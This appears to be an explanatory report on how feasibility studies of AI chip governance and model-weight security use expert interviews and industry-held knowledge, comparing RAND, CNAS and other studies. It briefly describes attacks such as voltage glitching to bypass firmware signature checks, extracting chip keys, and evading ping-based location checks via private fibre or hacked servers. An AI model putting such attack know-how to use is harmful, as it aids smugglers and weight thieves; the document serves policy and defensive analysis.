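# Expert Elicitation and Industry-Held Knowledge in Feasibility Studies of AI Hardware and Security

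## What outsiders can and cannot know about AI chips and data centres

A feasibility study of AI hardware or security assesses whether engineers could build a proposed technical measure, whether it would work, what it would cost, and under what conditions. The researchers usually work outside the companies that design and run the equipment. Many of the facts they need are industry-held knowledge, meaning facts about design, operation or cost that companies have but do not publish. The researchers therefore question engineers, security practitioners and officials, and must decide how far to trust the answers. The best-known case is the 2025–2026 dispute over whether Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, can tell where its chips are.

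### Two questions that need inside facts

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but some are smuggled there anyway. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, put them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then sent them to China. Exporters and the Commerce Department could not reliably tell who held a chip once it had left the United States.

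A chip might be able to report its own location, for instance by answering timing signals from servers at known places. How well this would work depends on whether a smuggler can copy the chip's secret keys, whether its existing firmware can answer promptly, and how often an honest owner's chip would fail the check because of an ordinary network fault. CNAS cited an estimate that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million, and wrote that the core functionality "could already be available" in an Nvidia software interface for the H100 chip, which Nvidia's engineers could have confirmed or ruled out.

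The other example is the theft of AI models. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, the model. Whether a company can protect its weights from a patient thief with a state's resources depends partly on hardware. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts data on its way to the chip and shuts out even the machine's administrators. CNAS judged in 2024 that the H100's version could not withstand an attacker with physical access. Protection also depends on how many employees can reach the weights, how the company vets them, and whether anyone would notice a very large file being copied out.

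A proposal that resists every attack can still fail for other reasons, such as being ready only after the chips it was meant for are obsolete. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews several hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware that support a rule about where or how the chip is used. For each mechanism, it discusses technical feasibility, possible attacks and open research questions. It also lists cost, operational impact and lead time as considerations for all of them.

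### The chip, the machine and the companies

An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor that does many small calculations at once. It also contains several small control processors that start the chip, manage it and protect its keys. These run low-level software called firmware, which normally carries a cryptographic signature that the manufacturer produces with a secret key. With secure boot, the chip checks the signature at start-up and refuses to run firmware that fails. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a companion feature, rollback protection, which makes the chip reject out-of-date versions as well. According to the paper, an attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes get unsigned firmware through by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check.

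Firmware signing can prevent researchers from installing a location feature even on chips they own. Petrie and Aarne conclude that firmware changes would probably need substantial help from chip designers, though not necessarily the main one, because several firms make components on the same board.

A chip can also prove its identity and condition to a distant computer, a procedure called attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reports that the H100 leaves the factory with a unique, unchangeable identity key burned into it, and signs its attestation reports with a key derived from identities embedded in the silicon. The newer Blackwell GPUs release the keys for a confidential session only after attestation has passed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Both of the examples above depend on attestation,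 because a location report is worthless if some other machine can sign it, and a developer has no good reason to send weights to a chip that cannot show it is running genuine firmware.

AI chips sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and data centres hold these servers in racks. One liquid-cooled Blackwell system connects 72 GPUs to 36 ordinary processors, and the largest installations link hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

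Several kinds of company are involved in producing and using AI chips. Nvidia designs chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. Server makers build them into machines. Cloud operators run data centres and rent out the computing power, and AI developers train and run models, often on rented machines. Some firms have several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and develops models.

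Nvidia appears unable to tell from sales records alone where all its chips end up. *Business*, the part of its filing for fiscal year 2026 that describes its operations, lists server manufacturers, system integrators and distributors among its direct customers. In *Segment Information*, which breaks down its revenue, Nvidia estimates that 76% of data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan belonged to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia is the firm best placed to know this figure, yet it gives investors an estimate. The estimate concerns revenue and has no bearing on what data the chips themselves could provide.

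Each company therefore knows a different part of the system, and no single interview will cover it.

| Company | Facts it holds | What outsiders can find |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Firmware source code and signing keys; how the chip guards its own keys; what each control processor does; design schedules | White papers, manuals, patents, some open-source drivers, academic tests on purchased chips |
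| Chip manufacturer | Production yields; test results for individual chips; how the factory handles chips and secrets | General descriptions of its manufacturing processes |
| Server maker | Board layouts; the origin and firmware of other components; names of buyers | Product manuals; inspection of a purchased server |
| Cloud operator | Fault rates; network layout; repair routines; which customer uses which machines | Regions served, terms of service, occasional engineering papers |
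| AI developer | Internal security practice; who can reach the weights; past incidents | Published security policies; incidents it discloses |

### How far the public record goes

Outsiders can learn more about a closed chip than the table may suggest, if they put in the work. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to reconstruct how confidential computing works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's white paper gave an overview, but it showed the important control processors in diagrams with little explanation. Its patents gave more detail, in legal language broad enough to cover many possible designs. Part of Nvidia's driver software is open source, so the researchers added code to it and watched which processor received which instruction. For the closed parts, they substituted modified software libraries and observed events indirectly. They also counted how many of the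 chip's control registers the security mode blocked and how many it left exposed. Then they checked their inferences against the patents.

The resulting account is fairly full but has some gaps. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia speakers said that one control processor, the Foundation Security Processor, handles attestation and sets up the confidential mode. In the patents, another processor, SEC2, does this work. Gu and colleagues could not settle which is right because the firmware is closed, but they suspect that the job moved from one processor to the other as the design evolved. The answer made no difference for their purpose, since both processors lie inside the trusted part of the chip, but it could matter to someone who wants to add a location feature and needs to know whose firmware has to change. They also had to test one GPU at a time, because the confidential mode on their machine, which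 held eight H100s, did not support several GPUs together.

Outsiders can answer some questions by buying or renting a chip. For example, they can time a workload with the security features on and then off. Benchmark studies of this sort exist for Blackwell and for the preceding generation, including *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Access to a chip does not reveal facts about the designer's own organisation, such as how long a hardware change takes to reach the market. Petrie and Aarne needed this figure, but Nvidia does not publish its design timelines. They relied on "some sources", who estimated three years from design to rollout for a major change, and assumed one to four years for all the leading chip designs. They then added 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones at the frontier of AI development, a range from the research institute Epoch AI, which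 gave a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The design step accounts for three years of that 4.2-year spread, and the chip designers could narrow that estimate from their own records.

### Why the private facts stay private

Trade secrets are the obvious reason outsiders cannot learn more about AI chips. Nvidia says it has spent more than $76.7 billion on research and development since its founding, and a competitor would gain a lot from learning in detail what that work produced. O'Gara and colleagues expect companies that own chips with a monitoring mechanism may also worry about exposing their own secrets.

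Security is a more debatable reason for secrecy. A description of how a chip guards its keys is useful to anyone trying to steal them, and Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia's product security team. But keeping a design secret also prevents outsiders from checking it. Petrie and Aarne want governance hardware to be open source and auditable, arguing that users need assurance against hidden back doors. Under either view, the keys have to stay secret. The case for hiding everything around them is weaker, so a researcher who hears "we can't discuss that for security reasons" may fairly ask whether the speaker means the keys or the rest of the design.

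Contracts prevent people from sharing information they would otherwise be happy to discuss. A server maker may receive design documents under a non-disclosure agreement, and a cloud operator must keep what its customers run confidential. Lawyers also worry about liability, because a written admission that a company knew of a weakness can be used as evidence after a breach.

Firms also have a bargaining position to protect. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a study of how regulators get information from firms, discusses this at length. The more a regulator learns about what companies are technically able to do, the more easily it can design and justify stricter rules later. One firm's disclosure affects the whole industry and cannot be undone. A chip designer that concedes a tracking feature would be cheap has weakened its position before any negotiation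 begins. The study also notes that firms may avoid learning about alternatives if the knowledge would bring pressure for costly changes. Some of the facts a feasibility study needs may therefore be unknown to anyone, including the company.

### Missing facts and shaded facts

Economists call this situation information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows facts that matter to another party's decision but that the other party cannot observe. It has two effects that researchers need to distinguish.

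One effect is that outsiders lack information they need. Coglianese and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration, while building a case for regulating tobacco, had a laboratory investigate whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. Its staff tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, working almost around the clock, but the results were useless. The agency's head, David Kessler, soon found much better information inside the industry. Firms own the process and have years of experience with it, so outsiders who try to reproduce their knowledge generally spend more to learn less.

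The other effect is that whoever holds the facts may gain by withholding or slanting them. Access does not solve this problem. A company can give a researcher a whole day with its engineers but choose which engineers, and those engineers can give accurate answers to the questions that suit their employer. The bias can run in either direction. A designer facing an unwelcome mandate gains if people think it infeasible, while a start-up that sells the mechanism gains if they think it ready. Coglianese and colleagues similarly note that regulated firms' interests diverge when a rule would cost one of them less than its rivals. The firm with the lower costs may want to share what it knows.

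Their model is of limited use here because, as they admit, it assumes that a firm either tells the full truth or keeps silent. Interviews mostly produce something in between. An engineer who says that a feature "would need new silicon" may be right about the version she has in mind but wrong about a simpler one that nobody asked her about. Researchers are also worse placed than the regulators in the model, because an agency can sometimes compel an answer and a think tank never can.

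### What expert elicitation is

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining judgements from people with special knowledge, often as numbers with stated uncertainty. Decision analysts developed it from the 1950s onwards, and regulators of air pollution and nuclear waste adopted it to estimate quantities they could not measure. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) sets minimum conditions for using the name. The question must be unambiguous, and the researchers must follow a formal protocol that keeps the questioning consistent and guards against known biases. They must also summarise the relevant evidence and share it with the experts. Someone, typically an independent party, then formally elicits each expert's judgement as a number or a probability distribution. In a study of chips, the researcher would ask for the probability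 that a team of a given size, with given equipment, extracts the key from a given chip within six months, rather than whether extracting it is "hard".

EPA also keeps value judgements out of expert elicitation. An expert can estimate how many smuggled chips a location check would catch, but elected or appointed decision-makers should decide whether catching them justifies the burden on honest buyers.

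Most of what feasibility studies call "expert input" is less structured than formal elicitation. In an informal consultation, researchers talk to knowledgeable people and take notes, and the results depend on whom they contact and how they phrase the question. Guidance from EFSA, the European Union's food-safety authority, recognises a semi-formal grade between informal collection and the full procedure. An opinion survey samples a population at random to find out how common a view is, whereas an elicitation, as EPA describes it, seeks the range of credible scientific judgement, including views that few people hold. If nine of twelve experts in an elicitation say "feasible", that is therefore no evidence that three-quarters of the field would agree. Peer review starts from a finished document. EPA's handbook, cited by TERA, a non-profit that organises reviews of chemical risk assessments,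 defines it as a documented critical review of a work product. A reviewer may therefore catch a wrong assumption about firmware only if it appears in the draft.

According to EPA, expert elicitation describes existing knowledge but creates no new data, because nobody measures anything. Granger Morgan, an engineer and policy scholar at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

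That account fits air pollution, where the experts have largely read the same published studies, better than it fits chips, where the expert may know unpublished details from having written the firmware. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* quotes a broader definition by Knol and colleagues, which includes making experts' unpublished knowledge explicit. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, by the same group, extends the method to qualitative matters such as assumptions and the structure of a model. Under the broader definition, one interview can cover both facts and judgements. An Nvidia engineer could look up which control processor signs the H100's attestation report, and her answer could be checked against the company's internal documents. Like anyone else, she could only estimate how long a state-backed team would need to forge such a report, and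 no document would settle the question. Her employer has an interest in both answers.

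## How published studies have used experts

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out what an AI company would have to do to stop thieves from copying the weights of a leading model. The team at RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, read academic papers, security companies' reports and government guidance, but relied heavily on interviews, especially for its recommendations. Two other RAND teams have since built on the study's framework. One of them also found that the study is among the sources that inform leading AI developers' own security policies (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, 2025).

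RAND involved experts in every step of its study. It first sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. The weakest is roughly one person with some training, several days and $1,000. The strongest is a state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. RAND then listed 38 types of attack that could help someone reach the weights, and estimated how feasible each was for each class. It used this analysis to define five security levels, one to withstand each class of attacker.

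### The 32 interviewees

RAND interviewed 6 national security officials who specialise in information security, 6 prominent experts from the security industry, and 2 specialists in insider threats (theft by an organisation's own people or with their help). It also interviewed 8 senior security staff and 6 other senior staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, and 4 independent AI experts who had worked at such companies.

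Fourteen of the 32 therefore worked at companies that would have to pay for whatever RAND recommended. This is hard to avoid because outsiders know too little about these firms' internal security. The fourteen may not all have been biased in the same direction, since a head of security may be more likely than the executive who approves the budget to welcome an outside report that argues for more security spending.

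The list has no category for chip designers or cloud operators, although one attack type is breaking the hardware's defences. Some interviewees may have had that background, since a few AI developers also design chips or run clouds, but the categories do not show whether any did.

In acknowledgments added in June 2024, RAND names 18 of the experts it consulted. The others chose not to be named. RAND does not list the experts' employers or attribute particular views to any of them. For example, it names Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, but does not say which scores he commented on or what he thought of the result. RAND warns that not every expert it consulted supports every conclusion.

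### Which attacks made the list

For each attack that an expert or a publication suggested, RAND looked for evidence that someone had carried it out against a real system. A documented case was enough to put the attack on the list. Without one, the attack could still qualify if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, and RAND included several AI-specific attacks on this basis. RAND also listed a small number of advanced attacks by states because several experts said they had happened, even though no public evidence existed.

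RAND lists the documented cases in an appendix, so anyone can check them. The majority rule is harder to assess because it counts only the experts who commented on the attack in question, and RAND does not say how many did. A majority could have been two experts out of three, for example.

Testimony requires the most trust from readers, but RAND had a good reason to admit it. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A list of only public cases would have been weakest on the attackers that matter most to a government. However, several witnesses may rely on the same source. Two officials who read the same classified report would seem to confirm each other independently, and RAND's methods chapter describes no check for this. The same problem would arise in a study of chips if three former colleagues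 from one firmware team all said that a feature was impossible.

### How the scores came about

Scores ranged from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) and roughly represented the likelihood that a single operation by an attacker of the given class would succeed. RAND's written definition counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The experts had to assume that the target was an average technology company with only widely available protection, plus any particular defence the attack was directed at. Their scores also had to reflect whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk.

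This largely meets EPA's requirement that questions in an expert elicitation be unambiguous, but the single-digit answer combines several judgments. An expert who answers 2 may think the attack is technically difficult, or may think it is easy but too risky for a government to try, and a company would want to know which.

The experts gave their first estimates individually. RAND combined these into tentative scores, showed them to the experts and asked for corrections. Finally, it held workshops where the experts could argue with each other in person.

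Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. There were 190 scores to settle, covering 38 attacks and five classes of attacker, and few people know about both password theft and the bribery of employees. RAND encouraged the experts to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This was a sensible use of their time, but it makes unchallenged scores hard to interpret, because the experts may have agreed with a score or may all have lacked the expertise to judge it. Experts who see a tentative score before giving their own may also stay close to it.

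RAND describes each published score as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, rounded to a whole number. It could not calculate a true average because some experts gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers. The team therefore had to decide where a remark such as "possible, but I've never seen it done" belongs on a five-point scale. Another team with the same notes might have set some scores a point higher or lower.

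A one-point change in a single expert's score can change which countermeasures a company needs. RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack in question, and it took "could" to mean a score above 1. Suppose that three experts score an attack 1, 1 and 2 for some class of attacker. The average rounds to 1, and a company that wants protection only from that class can skip the countermeasure. If one expert changes a 1 to a 2, the average rounds to 2 and the company needs it. Besides the scores, RAND considered how measures work together and whether a system has several layers of defence. It also revised the levels in further rounds with the experts, looking for compromises where they disagreed. RAND says that it followed no strict formula, so a reader cannot derive the security levels from the scores.

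### When evidence overrides opinion

RAND disregarded an expert's score if existing evidence directly contradicted it. Its example is an expert who calls an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that has already carried it out several times. RAND notes that even some senior security experts do not know about certain tools or assume they cannot work.

However, the rule mostly corrects experts who underrate attackers. A single documented attack can refute "infeasible", but it is hard to think of a document that would refute "feasible", since nobody can show that a secret attack has never happened. RAND can defend this imbalance because it argues that known attacks are only a fraction of the real number, and that its scores may still be too low. A researcher who applies the rule to another subject should check which errors it would correct there. In a study of location checks on chips, a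 working prototype would refute an engineer's claim that the feature cannot be built, but a mistaken claim that it can be built might go uncorrected for years.

RAND also reports where its averages hide disagreement among the experts. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about what the three weaker classes of attacker can do. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, recruiting insiders and the two strongest classes of attacker. Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

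A middling score could mean that every expert answered 3, that half answered 1 and half answered 5, or that nobody knew. RAND distinguishes these cases for broad categories of attack but not for individual scores. Its experts disagreed most about matters that academics seldom study and few attackers attempt. Outsiders have the least other information on these matters, so the disagreement is a problem for anyone who hopes that experts can fill gaps in the public record.

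### The method applied a second time

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel that RAND published in July 2026, covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, such as a more efficient way of training them. It keeps the 2024 report's five classes of attacker and five-level structure, and lists 44 types of attack, six of them new. It describes its procedure in more detail than the 2024 report did, which makes the procedure easier to criticize.

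Twenty experts took part. Two weeks before a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, the team sent out worksheets with definitions and asked for ratings of attacks and protective measures. Ten people then attended the two-day workshop, and ten contributed remotely in their own time. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. It followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and did not name any of the experts.

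A list of the participants' expertise partly makes up for the missing names. It includes four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence (spying through people, for example by bribery), three in hardware security, two managers of security products, and one person each for supply chains, radio attacks, AI research and AI safety. These entries add up to exactly 20, but according to a note under the list, some participants had more than one area of expertise, so the list leaves out either some second areas or some participants.

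The mix of experts probably affected the findings. Workshop participants consistently rated human intelligence as the most serious threat, and a panel with three human intelligence specialists and one AI researcher could be expected to take it seriously. They may well be right, since an employee can give away a training technique in conversation but not a file of weights. But the panel's rating would be stronger evidence if the panel had included more researchers who work with such techniques every day.

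The scoring also differed from the 2024 procedure. In their account of the method, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that experts rated each attack on a binary scale, in effect yes or no, and that the team combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale, using a formula they do not give. Elsewhere they describe the experts as rating attacks from 1 to 5, by the same methodology as in 2024. The same score can mean different things under the two procedures. If twenty experts each choose 3, they all think the attack moderately feasible. A proportional conversion of binary answers also gives 3 when ten of the twenty answer yes, although all twenty may be sure of their answers.

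Readers cannot easily settle the matter by checking the scores. The main text refers them to Appendix D for the full results, but the table of contents lists Appendix D as a guide to compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. No other appendix title mentions scores.

The team used the ratings to calculate "gap scores", which compare how capable the experts thought an attacker was with how well they thought the protective measures would work. For example, if experts rate an attack as highly feasible and the countermeasures at the matching level as weak, that level needs strengthening. The scores were a useful addition to general comments on a draft, because they tested the proposed levels against the experts' own judgements. The team also sought comments from the participants and from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of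 AI developers.

The team also sorted statements from the workshop and interviews by topic and by the speaker's role. It excluded people who had only filled in worksheets from this analysis and used only their ratings. Some of the twenty participants therefore gave ratings without reasons, which makes those ratings hard to challenge.

Perhaps the most informative result is a split by profession. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that costly physical measures, such as rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. Averaging the answers would have produced a middle position that hardly anyone held. Reporting the split lets readers ask whether the intelligence veterans have seen attacks that the others have not, or are simply used to working in shielded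 rooms.

The experts who wanted stricter security and those who stressed its harm to productivity hardly disagreed about the facts. Both groups accepted that strict measures would reduce productivity substantially and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the lost productivity. EPA would leave that question to decision-makers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to the companies.

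The workshop took place fourteen months before publication. The team collected comments on its draft after the workshop but does not report repeating the ratings. For judgements about what attackers can currently do, readers need the date of the judgement more than the publication date.

### Interviews and workshops that produced no scores

Experts can also help researchers decide what to look for. Mitch and colleagues studied how the US government might get AI developers to improve their security. Between January and March 2025, they conducted 17 interviews with people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity community. Using the 2024 security levels as a reference point, they asked which measures AI companies found hardest to put in place and what the government could offer that companies could not get elsewhere, such as threat intelligence.

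The team then looked for precedents for the kinds of cooperation the interviewees had suggested, and studied how existing rules work in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The study therefore relies less on any one person's word. If an interviewee says that companies need help with vetting their staff, the researchers can look up which government vetting programmes exist and who may use them. A biased interviewee can still steer the search by never mentioning a measure their company would rather avoid, but would find it hard to get a false claim past these checks.

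Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies, and that some of the federal experts they approached were reluctant to give interviews because a new administration was taking office and its policy was unknown. Both gaps matter to the study's question because company employees know best which measures are hard to implement, and federal officials know best what the government could provide. Seventeen interviews may be plenty for a study of this kind, but readers can't tell from the total how many came from each group.

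O'Gara and colleagues similarly used a workshop, held in August 2024, where researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed hardware-enabled mechanisms. The paper's summary does not say how many people took part, who they were, or how their views were recorded or combined. Its ten authors come from universities, RAND and two non-profit organisations, and none lists a chip designer as an employer.

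The paper ends its discussion of each mechanism with open questions, such as whether it would be best to limit how many chips someone can connect through cluster management software, network switches or the chips themselves. This format suits a workshop whose members disagree, because they can write down a question without agreeing on the answer. Listing open questions is also a weaker claim than giving feasibility ratings, so the thin description of the workshop is less of a problem than it would be in a study that reported ratings.

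Companies may already know the answers to questions that are open to academics. O'Gara and colleagues observe that Nvidia's H100 has dedicated circuits for encrypting its traffic with the rest of the machine. They reason that protecting a job spread over several GPUs would probably require similar circuits on the links between the GPUs, and that future chips may therefore have them. Nvidia's engineers already knew what they were putting into their next chips. O'Gara and colleagues also acknowledge that protections against tampering may be hard to test on real AI chips without the designers' cooperation, and suggest starting with FPGAs, which are chips that researchers can reconfigure after purchase. FPGAs would allow some tests, but could not show how the protection behaves on a chip that draws hundreds of watts.

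### A taxonomy built from publications alone

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware by reviewing the published literature, without consulting experts. Its four-grade scale is adapted from one that engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

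Each rating reflects the most advanced state publicly documented, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more conservative view. For example, sources disagreed about counting the calculations a chip performs, which could show how much AI training it has done. In an earlier analysis, RAND had pointed out that the H100 already contains counters of this kind and that a designer could adapt them. Other researchers rated such mechanisms as immature because no working prototype existed. Ansari rated them "requires R&D". Readers can look up the same publications and dispute this rating, which none of the interview studies allows to the same degree.

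This openness means the ratings cannot reflect anything companies keep to themselves. Ansari admits that classified or proprietary work may have taken some mechanisms further than the literature shows. This is a serious possibility for software-based tracking of a chip's location, which the taxonomy rates as near-term. If Nvidia's existing software held the core of such a feature, as CNAS thought possible, the mechanism was closer to "currently deployable".

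Private knowledge could also lower a rating. A designer who tried a mechanism and dropped it because it slowed the chip too much would have little reason to publish the failure. The conservative rule offers some protection here, because it guards against enthusiasm in the literature. But when the rule errs, it makes mechanisms look less ready than they are, which benefits any company that would rather not build them.

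Ansari could not always take a conservative estimate from the literature, because some questions had no published answer. One proposed design would scatter thousands of small security circuits, each with about 40,000 transistors, across a chip. Ansari suspects, based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, that this is too few transistors if the circuits must also resist attackers who measure their power consumption. Another design would pass all of a chip's traffic through a separate guard processor, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much that would slow the chip down. Chip designers routinely make such estimates, so a short conversation with one might have helped more than further reading.

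Ansari's taxonomy still relies on expert judgement indirectly, through the estimates it cites. Its main conclusion is that the mechanisms most useful for an international treaty may arrive too late, after chip manufacturing has spread beyond the few firms that now dominate it. This depends on other researchers' estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. Nobody has measured these periods, because nobody has built the mechanisms. They are judgements, like the three-year figure that Petrie and Aarne took from unnamed sources, and citing them does not make them more reliable. Ansari describes such figures as reported estimates that nobody has independently verified. Researchers who repeat them should do the same, or find out who made the estimates and on what basis.

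### The studies compared

The table sets out what each study discloses about its use of experts.

| Study | Experts | Number | Named? | Task | Treatment of disagreement | What a reader cannot reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024), model weights | Security officials, security industry, current and former AI company staff, insider-threat specialists | 32 | 18 named, without employers; the rest anonymous | Suggest attacks and defences; score feasibility from 1 to 5; comment on drafts | Rounded "center of mass"; evidence overrides opinion; the text describes the main disputes | How many experts stood behind each score and how far apart they were |
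| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026), AI know-how | Mostly security specialists, with one AI researcher | 20, plus interviews with 8 experts | No, but a list shows their fields | Rate attacks and protective measures; discuss both | Combined ratings; the text describes splits by profession | How yes-or-no answers became five-point scores |
| Mitch and colleagues (2025), security rules | Federal government, AI industry, cybersecurity | 17 interviews | No | Identify measures that are hard to implement and help the government could give | No stated procedure | How many interviewees came from each group |
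| O'Gara and colleagues (2025), hardware-enabled mechanisms | Researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy | Not given | No list of participants | Explore mechanisms, attacks and research needs | Unsettled points become open questions | Who attended and which points came from them |
| Ansari (2026), 20 hardware mechanisms | None; one author reviewed the literature | 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable | The more conservative source prevails | How far unpublished work has progressed |

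## Deciding what to ask and whom to ask

RAND's single-digit scores combined how hard an attack is with whether a government would risk trying it. Asking "Is it feasible?" is worse, because a yes or no answer depends on the state of the chip, the attacker's skill, the price, the date and the expert's own standard for what is good enough. Two engineers who agree on the facts can therefore give opposite answers.

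*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, includes views from people at three chip-industry companies. Scott Best, who works on silicon security at the chip firm Rambus, called a central difficulty of locating chips "solvable". Mike Borza of Synopsys, which makes chip-design tools, expected "huge costs", drained batteries and easy evasion. Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon described a 2020 analysis in which location tracking would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one.

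The three men, one apparently in favour and two against, were answering different questions. Best meant a chip that times its distance from trusted servers over a network. Borza meant a device that works out its position from mapped radio signals such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Wood's figure was for programming and testing chips in secure rooms at a subcontractor's plant. Nobody priced a firmware update for a data-centre GPU, which has no battery and sells for thousands of times as much as a microcontroller.

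### Facts, judgements, forecasts and preferences

The solution is to split the question before the first interview, working backwards from the decision. For example, ping-based location verification narrows down where a chip could be by timing signals between it and servers at known locations. An official deciding whether to require it needs answers to at least the following questions.

| Question | Kind | Where the answer can come from |
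|---|---|---|
| Does the chip hold a unique secret key? | Fact | Published documents, tests on a purchased chip |
| Can its present firmware sign a random number sent by a server, without producing a full attestation report? | Fact, probably private | The chip designer |
| What would it cost a well-equipped team to extract the key? | Engineering judgement | People who attack chips for a living, the designer's security staff |
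| How many months would five engineers need to write and test the update? | Engineering judgement | Current and former firmware engineers |
| What share of exported chips will run the update by the end of 2028? | Forecast | Several kinds of expert, answering with probabilities |
| How many false alarms a year are acceptable for each smuggled chip found? | Preference | Elected or appointed decision-makers |

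Someone may be able to look up a fact. No document settles an engineering judgement, but people with experience of similar work give better answers than people without it. Forecasts depend on events that nobody controls. The EPA leaves preferences to decision-makers, but an expert's own preferences can affect their answer without anyone noticing. For example, "it's not practical" may mean "I wouldn't pay for it".

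Published estimates often mix technical questions with questions about what people will do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and allows one to two years for development plus a year for mass production and retrofitting. An engineer who has shipped secure enclosures has a basis for judging the development time, but much less for predicting whether owners would hand over their installed chips for retrofitting. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* separates topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which no such experts exist. A firmware engineer's prediction of what Congress will do belongs in the second category, regardless of her technical skill.

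### One answer for someone who knew everything

Decision analysts test a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact, past and future, but will not guess what the questioner meant. If she would need clarification before answering, the question isn't ready to ask.

The question "Will location verification work on the H100 by 2028?" is too vague to put to experts. It doesn't specify how precisely the chip must be located, whether Nvidia cooperates, or who is trying to cheat. A well-defined version is: "On 1 January 2028, will an unmodified H100 running firmware signed by Nvidia return a signed reply to a server 500 km away within 10 milliseconds, in at least 95 of 100 attempts?" This version is clumsy and covers only one part of the original question, but two experts who disagree about it are at least disagreeing about the same claim.

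Ratings in words tend to fail the clairvoyant test. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate the effectiveness of ping-based verification as "high", meaning that brokers, shell companies and well-resourced state-linked buyers would find it difficult to evade. They say that the ratings are their own judgement and that they ran no tests. They also describe ways to evade the method, such as private fibre lines and hacked servers. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where Grunewald works, expressed doubt that such methods could reliably locate chips held by determined adversaries. The clairvoyant could not say whether the two studies conflict, because "difficult" has no threshold. She could answer a question that has one, such as whether evasion would cost a smuggler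 more than $1 million.

"Cost" also needs to be defined. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite IAPS for their figures, put the firmware alone at under $1 million and the network of servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An engineer asked whether "about a million dollars" sounds right could honestly answer yes or no, depending on whether they count the servers.

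A precise question can still be too narrow, because an engineer may answer it without mentioning a simpler design. It helps to ask first about the function, for example, "What is the smallest change that would let this chip sign a number sent by a server?"

### How timing limits a chip's location

Few engineers are willing to talk, so researchers should not use interviews for questions that a manual or a rented chip can answer. Gu and colleagues have already established that the H100 has its own key, but not which control processor signs with it, so interviewers need to ask only about the processor.

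The physics of the method is also public. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. A server sends the chip an unpredictable number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the total time. The signal covers the distance twice, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km between server and chip:

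maximum distance in km = 100 × (round-trip time − time the chip takes to reply), with both times in milliseconds.

*Low-Power Distance Bounding* (Ranganathan, Danev and Capkun, 2014) gives the general formula for distance, d = c(τ − t)/2, where c is the signal's speed, τ the round-trip time and t the device's processing delay. The paper deals with radio devices such as access cards, but the reasoning applies here too.

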